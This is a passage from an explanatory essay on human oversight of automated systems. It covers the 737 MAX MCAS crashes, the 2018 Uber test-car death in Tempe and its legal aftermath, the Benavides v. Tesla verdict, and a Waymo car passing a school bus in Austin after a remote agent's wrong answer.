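The figures come from one observer, who was sometimes busy taking notes and knew some aircraft better than others. Other researchers reported that crews caught 36% of errors on real flights and 63% in a simulator, probably in part because the researchers did not record such trivial deviations. Most of the deviations Berman saw did no visible harm.

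All these studies measure departures from a written procedure, so they cannot show how often crews would catch an unanticipated failure. But Berman saw pilots notice things they were not required to check. One first officer saw during take-off that the captain had not engaged the autothrottle, and switched it on.

### How one sensor pushed the nose down

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to lift the nose when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. If this angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose down when the angle was high.

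The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how the original version of MCAS worked. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and it took its reading from one of two angle-of-attack sensors. If the reading was too high, MCAS moved the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. The pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on their control wheels, but if the reading was still too high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

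This makes sense if the sensor works, because lowering the nose reduces the angle of attack and MCAS then stops. But a broken sensor may keep reporting a high angle whatever the aircraft does, so MCAS could start again each time the pilots corrected the nose.

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the speed and altitude displays on the two sides disagreed. The automated system MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The pilots countered each push until the last few, which they only partly offset, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea.

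A different crew had survived the same fault on the same aircraft the day before. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that a third pilot in the cockpit's spare seat recognised what was happening and told the crew to use two cutout switches that disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor. The NTSB, relying on a preliminary Indonesian report, credits the crew and does not mention him. If the committee is right, this resembles Three Mile Island, where a newcomer who was not running the plant found the leak.

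After landing, the captain reported the speed and altitude warnings but not the shaking column or the use of the cutout switches, so the next crew did not learn what had saved the previous flight.

On 10 March 2019, the reading from the left angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees higher than the right. After MCAS had pushed the nose down twice, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. This stopped MCAS, but the stabilizer was still holding the nose down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on their control columns. Half a minute before impact, they seem to have restored power to the electric trim and briefly trimmed the nose up. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed it down again.

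### What Boeing had and had not anticipated

Boeing had considered that MCAS might move the stabilizer when it should not. In a functional hazard assessment, engineers list the ways a function could fail and rate how serious each failure would be. The rating determines how much protection the design needs. Boeing rated the MCAS failure "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

The rating depended on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would readily recognise the movement, immediately trim against it and, if it continued, follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions. According to the House committee, federal guidance assumed a response time of four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had described the result as "catastrophic".

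Boeing tested the hazard by making the stabilizer move in a simulator, without simulating the sensor fault that might cause it. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. They did not also have to deal with a shaking column or conflicting speed and altitude readings.

| What happened on the accident flights | What Boeing had considered beforehand |
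|---|---|
| MCAS moved the stabilizer without good reason | Boeing tested this, up to the most that MCAS could command, and rated it "major" |
| MCAS did this repeatedly | Engineers and test pilots discussed it and judged it no worse than a single movement |
| A false sensor reading set it off | An employee raised concerns about faulty readings in 2016, but the hazard tests did not include one |
| Several other warnings appeared at once | Neither the simulator tests nor the safety assessment covered their combined effect |

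Boeing had anticipated most of the separate events, but not how they would look to a crew when they happened together. The runaway-stabilizer procedure also fit the situation poorly, because Boeing expected pilots to recognise a runaway by its continuous movement, whereas MCAS moved the stabilizer for about ten seconds, stopped and began again.

Boeing relied on pilots to notice a fault in a system that most of them had never heard of. In March 2016, a few hours after managers approved a redesign that let MCAS work at lower speeds, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. Its chief technical pilot for the 737 told the FAA that MCAS "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope", and the FAA agreed to the request. The committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about the redesign.

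The manager responsible for the whole design also did not know the facts that should have raised doubts. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee that when he approved MCAS, he did not know that it used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a ten-second delay could be catastrophic. The engineers who knew these facts reported to other managers.

### The alert that did not work

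Boeing had provided an alert for a faulty sensor, which was meant to appear on the pilots' display if the readings of the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. The alert was a standard feature, but it worked only on aircraft whose buyers had also paid for a dial showing the angle of attack, and fewer than 20% of aircraft had one.

The House committee traces this to a fix for a different problem. In early 2015 the software company Collins delivered versions in which the alert worked without the dial. Boeing then found that the alert could appear even when a sensor was sending no valid data, which made it meaningless. Collins solved this in July by having the software check that the dial was showing before it displayed the alert. Boeing confirmed in testing that the false alerts had stopped and accepted the fix, but nobody seems to have checked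 whether the alert still appeared when it should.

Boeing discovered the mistake in August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the MAX, and postponed the fix until 2020, to be done along with the software for a new model. Boeing prepared a notice to airlines but never sent it. It kept delivering aircraft on which the alert did not work, and in August 2018 it produced a manual for Lion Air that described the alert as working.

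A Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf knew about the fault and agreed to the delay. That employee might have been expected to tell the FAA, but the agency learned of the fault only after the Lion Air crash, according to AIN's *Boeing Describes Why Max Did Not Carry Disagree Alert* (2019). Boeing told Southwest Airlines in late November 2018 and United at the end of March 2019, after the second crash, according to Fox Business' *Boeing knew of Max software issue for a year before telling airlines*.

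Boeing's *737 MAX Updates* (2019) maintained that the alert was not a safety feature, because pilots' procedures relied on other instruments. This is partly persuasive, since the alert would not have stopped MCAS and the Lion Air pilots already had more warnings than they could easily interpret. It might have helped more on the ground. If it had appeared on the flight before the crash, the captain could have reported it, and mechanics would have had a reason to examine the sensor. The committee lists this as one of three missed chances to find the fault, along with the sensor's rebuilding at a Florida workshop and its installation in Indonesia.

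### Between the two crashes

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA were responsible for deciding whether the rest of the fleet was safe. By early November 2018 they knew that a false sensor reading could repeatedly push the nose down. Boeing issued a bulletin on 6 November. The next day the FAA issued an emergency order describing the effects of a false reading and instructing pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight.

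The failure was now anticipated, but pilots still had to recognise it among the same warnings. They had better instructions, but the software was unchanged and still relied on a single sensor. Boeing started work on new software. In December, a Boeing safety review board again concluded that the missing alert was not a safety issue, and the company told the FAA that it had discussed repeated activation during development.

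An internal FAA analysis that month estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the Ethiopian crash and after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

In the five months between the crashes, Boeing and the FAA understood the fault well enough to describe it to pilots, and they judged that pilots could be the safeguard until the new software was ready. Failure to notice the fault was therefore not the main problem during that period.

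### Whether the crews should have coped

William Langewiesche, a journalist and former professional pilot, argued in the *New York Times Magazine* in September 2019 that poor airmanship was central to both crashes. On this view, MCAS caused a kind of runaway stabilizer, for which pilots have long had a simple remedy. Some evidence supports this. One crew landed safely, the Lion Air pilots held off MCAS for several minutes without using the cutout switches, and the Ethiopian pilots flew after the FAA had issued its order.

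Two American pilots told Congress it was wrong to blame the crews. Daniel Carey, who led the union for American Airlines pilots, rejected the idea that US-trained pilots would have avoided the crashes. Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, said pilots must be able to handle emergencies but manufacturers should not build in "inadvertent traps". The captains of both crashed flights and the Lion Air first officer had thousands of hours on 737s, but the Ethiopian Airlines first officer had only 207.

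The NTSB took up a different question. Its chairman said that the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA assumed, and the NTSB stressed that it was not analysing the pilots' actions. It examined whether a manufacturer had good grounds for expecting such actions from pilots in general. The distinction matters because the risk of a crash on a given flight is roughly

*chance that MCAS activates falsely* × *chance that the crew does not counter it in time*

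Boeing's rating assumed that a crew facing the fault was very unlikely to lose control. Yet none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, and two of them crashed. If each crew had a 1 in 100 chance of losing control, the odds of two or more losses in three such flights would be about 1 in 3,400. This assumes that the crews' chances were independent and that no other crews met the fault and handled it without reporting it. Better training might have saved one or both flights, but that does not justify an assessment that had to hold for almost every crew.

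The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It said the FAA should have manufacturers reconsider any assessment, on the MAX or another airliner, that assumed pilots would act immediately and correctly, and take account of every warning that might accompany the fault. The FAA should also tell foreign regulators about this, develop methods to test assumptions about pilots, and write those methods into its rules. Finally, it should set standards for systems that show pilots which of several warnings to deal with first, and then require those systems on airliners.

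In 2002 a joint study by the FAA and the industry had already found no methods for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB's remedies, like the failure analyses it recommended after the Royal Majesty grounding, cover only faults that somebody has listed.

### The rules on pilots' responses

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can alter an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. The Act also directed the FAA to require that safety assessments of significant design changes consider realistic pilot response times.

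In 2024 the FAA revised its general rule on system safety assessments, 14 CFR 25.1309. Under the revised rule, aircraft must give pilots information about unsafe conditions in time for them to act, and manufacturers must design systems to minimise crew errors. The rule sets no fixed time for pilots to recognise a failure, so manufacturers still have to justify their assumptions and the FAA has to judge them.

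The MAX now depends less on its pilots. The FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020 with software that compares the two sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree. The NTSB recommended the same kind of safeguard after the Royal Majesty grounding, when it called for comparing independent receivers. MCAS can now push the nose down only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. In 2022 Congress required Boeing to add to the MAX fleet a further source for the angle of attack, calculated from other data, and a way to silence false stall warnings.

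### Flying with fewer pilots

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed having only one pilot keep watch for part of the flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of two ideas. In the first, one pilot would fly during long stretches of cruise while the other slept. In the second, a single pilot would fly the whole journey.

EASA published the results of its single-pilot research in June 2025. Researchers led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre concluded that safety equivalent to that of two pilots "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with one pilot in current cockpits, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that present technology could not adequately reduce the risk of a lone pilot falling ill, becoming tired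 or drowsy, or making a mistake with nobody there to cross-check it. These risks remained even when one pilot flew alone only in cruise.

FLYER reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, welcomed the finding. Its members' jobs are at stake, but the researchers' conclusion does not depend on the association's support. The finding does not amount to a ban, and the researchers did not show that flying with one pilot is unsafe. EASA expects further research and new cockpit technology before it reconsiders.

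In Dismukes and Berman's figures, crews caught only 18% of deviations, but they caught about a third of the errors in operating the aircraft. A lone pilot would have to find all of these errors without help. Confusing failures can also happen in cruise. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus cruising over the Atlantic. The captain was resting, and the two co-pilots at the controls did not work out what was wrong before the aircraft crashed. With one pilot on duty, the colleague woken to help would have to take over in an emergency without having followed what led up to it, which Bainbridge thought was very difficult.

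## The 2018 Uber test-car death in Tempe: one person assigned to notice everything

Airliners still carry two pilots, but in the autumn of 2017 Uber cut the crew of its self-driving test cars from two people to one, who had to watch the road, supervise the software and record anything unusual. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was unhurt.

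The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own automated driving system. It drove itself on routes that Uber had mapped, and Vasquez was there to take over if it went wrong. The NTSB's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses the car's data and camera footage to reconstruct what the software and the operator did.

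### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at 44 mph and was about 350 feet away when its radar detected Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as "other", an unknown object, and assumes it is stationary | Still looking down |
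| 4.2 | Vehicle, assumed stationary | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, expected to continue along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, assumed stationary, then expected to continue along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's path; plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
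| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; recognises an emergency and begins a one-second delay | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Ends the delay, sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at about 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The sensors tracked Herzberg the whole time, but the software failed to predict where she was going. It based each prediction on an object's classification and previous positions, and it discarded those positions whenever the classification changed. It therefore treated Herzberg, who was walking steadily across the road, as a series of new objects with no history of movement. The software also assigned no expected direction to objects classified as "other", so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were already in the car's path.

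The software also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a person's path from their movement, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

Uber knew that people crossed roads this way. It trained operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met real ones. The company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Where Herzberg crossed, the wide central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, next to signs directing people to use the crosswalk. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that the crash was predictable "except for the exact time and place". Uber had foreseen the hazard but left it to the operator. The failure still counts as unanticipated because the software had no working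 way to deal with it.

### Why the car did not brake

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road, or applying the brakes more abruptly than a set limit. In an emergency, the software was designed to do nothing for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". Uber was worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for an obstacle that was not there. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over.

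The software gave the operator no alert when the delay began. If braking within the limits could still prevent a collision after the delay, the car would brake. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe. Vasquez therefore heard the alert only a fifth of a second before impact. About 19 minutes earlier, when the system warned her that it was disengaging, she had taken control within three seconds. An earlier alert might have made her look back at the road in time.

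Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved Herzberg, although it has attracted much of the criticism. The car's late recognition of her and its gentle braking together did more harm than the delay. Because the car limited how abruptly it could brake, it needed about a second to reach the full permitted force. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that it would still have hit her at more than 30 mph if it had begun braking at once.

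The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked 1.4 seconds before it. The car missed her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo has an interest in such a result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, restaged the crash with a dummy and found that a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

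When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it had changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo on which braking command should take priority. Uber could apparently have solved both problems before putting the cars on public roads.

### One operator and a camera that few people checked

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's test cars carried two people. The driver watched the road and was ready to take over. The other person, called an event tagger, sat alongside with a laptop, followed the car's planned path and noted anything odd. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, after fitting a tablet that made tagging easier. Uber told the NTSB that this change let it put more test cars on the road. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people (Fortune, 2019).

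Uber's rules required the remaining operator to watch the road and the system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, intervene in an emergency and report unusual events on the tablet. Reporting events meant occasionally looking away from the road.

The experiments on pairs suggest that a second person might not have doubled the attention on the road. But partners in the Berlin experiments sat behind a partition, whereas Uber's two-person crews had sat side by side. A tagger who missed Herzberg could still have seen that the driver was watching television and told her to stop. The NTSB likewise thought that a second person would have watched for hazards and reminded the driver of her responsibilities.

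Nobody sat in the next seat, so the only check on the operator was a camera facing her. Its recording shows that Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the console, where she had put her phone. On her first lap of the route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times. A streaming service's records show that her account was playing a television program throughout the trip.

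Supervisors rarely looked at such recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 operators using phones, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Uber kept no record of how many recordings it had checked, so nobody can say how common phone use was. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in late 2017.

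Uber had the recordings it needed to give operators the kind of individual feedback that kept partners careful in Cymek's experiment. It could also easily measure whether the operator was looking at the road.

Nobody at Uber's self-driving division had the sole job of asking whether these arrangements were safe. The division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also did the work of a safety manager.

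Arizona also relied on the operator. The governor's 2015 order required only that someone inside or outside the car be able to direct its movement if necessary. A March 2018 order required companies testing empty cars to send the state a written statement about safety, but Uber did not have to send one because its cars had an operator inside.

### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed these contributing factors:

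- Uber assessed safety risks inadequately, oversaw its operators ineffectively and had no adequate means of dealing with complacency. The NTSB attributed all of this to an inadequate safety culture.
- Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Tests found a high level of methamphetamine in her blood.
- The Arizona Department of Transportation did not sufficiently oversee the testing of automated vehicles.

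The order of these findings makes the operator the main cause, but the NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. The NTSB's one recommendation to Uber was to finish setting up a safety management system. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to require companies to submit safety reports, which had been voluntary, and to evaluate them. It also asked Arizona to make companies apply before testing and explain how they would deal with inattentive operators.

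Uber had already changed most of what had failed. It restored the second crew member and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. A new camera sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and braked without the delay. In Uber's simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber also moved operator training into a separate safety department. At first, it tested only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph.

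### Whether anyone could have kept the watch

One argument against blaming Vasquez is that people can have a duty to do only what they are able to do. The NTSB itself wrote of monitoring automation for failures that "humans are very poor at this task". If no ordinary person could have kept the watch that Uber assigned her, Vasquez did not fail in a duty. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, raises a similar question about whether Vasquez, or anyone else, could reasonably be expected to respond instantly.

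The reply is that, although people cannot stay alert indefinitely, Vasquez did not lose concentration while trying to watch the road. Her account was streaming a show, and Uber's rules forbade using a phone while operating the car. She had accepted the job, had completed at least three weeks of training for it, and could have put her phone away.

The timing also makes it unlikely that Vasquez turned to the show because a long watch that evening had worn down her attention. She started streaming it at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road, and the crash came 39 minutes into the drive. Complacency is a better explanation, since after 73 uneventful trips she may have stopped expecting to have to intervene.

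It is less certain that an attentive operator would have saved Herzberg. The NTSB estimated that one would have had two to four seconds to notice her and begin to respond. Four nights after the crash, a police officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a colleague with a bicycle at the edge of the road from 637 feet away, but the officer knew what to look for. An ordinary driver who sees someone in the road brakes, while Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent. An operator who had seen Herzberg might have used up much of the available time waiting to see whether the car would slow down.

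The argument from ability therefore does little to excuse Vasquez for watching a show, but it is a strong argument against Uber. The company could not reasonably rely on one unsupervised person as the last safeguard when it had already caught 18 operators on their phones. One can blame Vasquez for using her phone and still hold that Uber should have expected somebody to do what she did.

### Elish's "moral crumple zone"

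A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) argues that a human operator in Vasquez's position can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, but that this protects the technology and the people behind it while harming the operator. It happens when control is spread among designers, managers, software and operators, but responsibility stays with the nearest person.

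Elish finds the pattern at Three Mile Island, where early headlines blamed human error and coverage mentioned the confusing control room much later, if at all. She also finds it in the crash of Air France flight 447. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it hands control back as specified, so if the pilots then fail to cope, the failure is officially theirs alone.

After the crash, television stations repeatedly showed video of Vasquez looking down and then gasping. Within days, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that Vasquez might be charged. In its preliminary report, the NTSB later said that the software had failed to recognise Herzberg and that the Volvo's own braking was off. Elish accepts that Vasquez's conduct was one of several causes, but asks whether her role made sense, given how badly people take over from automation at the last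 moment.

Elish defines a moral crumple zone as responsibility misplaced onto someone with limited control. One objection is that this idea fits Vasquez worse than it fits the other operators. The crew at Three Mile Island had misleading instruments, and the Air France pilots faced contradictory warnings. Vasquez had a clear view of the road and could have taken control at any moment by touching the brake. Although she had little control over how the software classified Herzberg, she could decide whether to watch a show. The idea also needs a standard for how much blame each party deserves, because otherwise nobody can tell misplaced blame from blame that is fair but incomplete.

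Elish limits her argument to public perceptions of blame and does not address legal liability. She also describes a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Newspapers blamed the computer, partly because months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the story became public. She therefore expects operators to absorb most blame just after a highly publicised accident. Her account is more useful for warning about early judgements than for deciding how far Vasquez was to blame.

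### Who faced criminal charges

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. In March 2019 Yavapai's county attorney, Sheila Polk, decided there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Polk (2019) gave no reasons in her letter, so outsiders cannot tell whether she thought Uber had behaved acceptably or that no criminal offence fitted what it had done. She sent the case back to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

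Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Billeaud and Snow, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*). According to the Arizona State Law Journal, the court could reduce the conviction from a felony to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona.

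This outcome resembles the one Elish warned about, since the only person convicted was the one in the driver's seat. But her plea agreement didn't establish how much of the fault was hers, and because of the settlement, no civil jury compared her conduct with Uber's.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury in Florida did make such a comparison, in a case about a privately owned car. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot can steer and control speed, but the driver must supervise it. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

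On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技. The award against Tesla was about $243 million, made up of about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which the jury imposed only on Tesla.

Both drivers had stopped watching because of a phone. If anything, Vasquez had the clearer duty to notice, because Uber had trained and paid her to watch, while McGee was a customer. Yet Uber faced no criminal charge and Tesla faced a very large verdict. Much of this difference comes from the kind of proceeding. A prosecutor decides whether each party committed a crime, while a civil jury can find that two parties caused the same death and assign each a percentage of the blame. Lawmakers can also decide in advance who is responsible, as Britain has done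 by giving people in some automated cars immunity for how the car drives.

The verdict counts against the idea that operators always take the blame for automation, but it fits Elish's narrower expectation that blame spreads once people have had time to examine the evidence, since the trial came six years after the crash. The victims' lawyer told reporters that Tesla had misrepresented what Autopilot could do, while Tesla argued that a carmaker should not have to pay for a reckless driver, according to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*.

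Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the award or at least cut the punitive damages to roughly $128 million, three times the compensation.

The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing the company makes no sense when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. The percentages alone do not support this conclusion, because they measure each party's share of responsibility for the harm, and a company that bears a third of the responsibility may still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment.

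The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that the verdict would oblige carmakers to add features that are not industry standard. This objection concerns the duty to notice more directly, because the verdict would let a jury decide after a crash what a manufacturer should have done to guard against an inattentive driver. The appeal was pending in August 2026, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

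## Waymo and the school buses of Austin, 2025 to 2026: failures noticed by outsiders

Uber paid an operator to watch each test car whenever it was moving. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, assigns nobody to watch a particular car. During the 2025–26 school year, its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children in Austin, Texas. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a bus that is showing its stop signals. Most of the cases that became public came from cameras that the Austin school district uses to catch human drivers doing the same thing.

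### Who watches a car without a driver

Waymo's software drives the car and makes the first check of what is on the road. When a situation is unclear, the software can send a question to remote assistance staff, who answer it but do not steer the car. Other Waymo staff review data from the whole fleet, and two internal committees decide what to do about the problems found. Outside the company, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects and can press for recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected incidents and makes nonbinding recommendations.

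According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the remote staff can watch and rewind live video from the car's outside cameras and see a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected. Mostly they answer questions, such as which lane a row of traffic cones closes. They can also ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. The software weighs this advice and keeps control of the car.

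The remote staff do not watch the cars between questions. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The company rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because dispatchers monitor each flight from start to finish.

This arrangement avoids the problem that Bainbridge described, since nobody has to watch an uneventful screen, and each request specifies what the agent should look at. But an agent can catch a mistake only if the software requests help, which it doesn't do when it assigns high confidence to a wrong decision. The people who review Waymo's fleet data have to notice those failures, and they see them only afterward.

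Most remote staff also cannot move a car that has stopped. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only the Event Response Team, a US-based group that handles crashes and other safety incidents, can do so. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that the team did not move a stalled Waymo during a shooting in Austin, and a police officer had to get in and drive it away.

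### The question on East Oltorf Street

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. It flashed its red lights and extended its two stop arms, signs that swing out from the driver's side. It was daylight, and the weather was clear. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how a vehicle with an automated driving system then passed the bus.

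An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car then passed the bus on the Waymo's side of the road before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo and a car behind it drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but there was no crash.

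The software had correctly treated the signals as possibly active, and the car was already doing what the law required when the human check removed that caution.

Two watchers make a car safer if either of them can keep it stopped, because the car then passes the bus only when both are wrong. On East Oltorf Street, the agent's answer alone decided whether the car went. Under that rule, whenever the software refers a decision to an agent, the chance of a mistake is the agent's own error rate, however accurate the software's assessment was. Under the safer rule, though, a car might wait indefinitely beside a parked bus with its lights off. Waymo needs someone who can tell such a car to go, but it could require stronger evidence for "go" than for "stay", for instance by having two agents answer separately.

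The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent said no. The agent may have misread the video, or may have been misled by four other drivers who had already passed the bus as if its signals were off.

Waymo has stressed that its software can reject bad advice. This safeguard is sensible when an agent proposes a path and the sensors detect a pedestrian in it. But when the software requests help because it could not resolve a question alone, it has little basis for rejecting the reply.

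### What Congress learned about remote staff

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies that operate automated vehicles, including Waymo and Tesla, to ask about their remote staff. All seven said their software would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, cites the Austin incident as a reason to doubt this.

Every company refused to disclose how often its remote staff step in. This is the most important gap for anyone judging how well those staff keep watch, because outsiders cannot calculate an error rate without knowing how many questions the staff answer. One wrong answer about a school bus is alarming if they answer fifty such questions a year, but much less so if they answer fifty thousand.

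The Senate report gives more space to who the remote staff are and where they work. Half of Waymo's work overseas, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Signals take about 250 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an overseas agent, compared with 150 for an agent in the United States. The report raises the possibility that an agent's lack of a US licence, or a slow connection, explains the January mistake. The licence is an unlikely explanation because the agent was in Michigan. The connection is also unlikely, since the stop arms were out both before and after the agent answered and a fraction of a second would have made no difference. The report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but notes that nobody has established a limit for remote advice.

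The report found no federal standards for remote assistance. Markey urged NHTSA to investigate and said he was working on legislation, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*.

Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, objects that some of the public reaction treated the existence of remote staff as a scandal, and wants people to talk about the partnership between humans and automated vehicles as normal. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, is much more critical of Waymo but also expects remote staff to remain. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the question is whether the car and the remote assistant are acceptably safe together. The January incident supports this view, because a test of the software alone would have shown the car stopping correctly, and a test of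 the agent alone might have used clearer questions.

### Who noticed, and how

By January 2026 Waymo had changed its software and issued a recall to keep its cars from passing stopped school buses. The events began in Atlanta on 22 September 2025, when someone filmed a Waymo coming out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. The car halted, then drove around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm.

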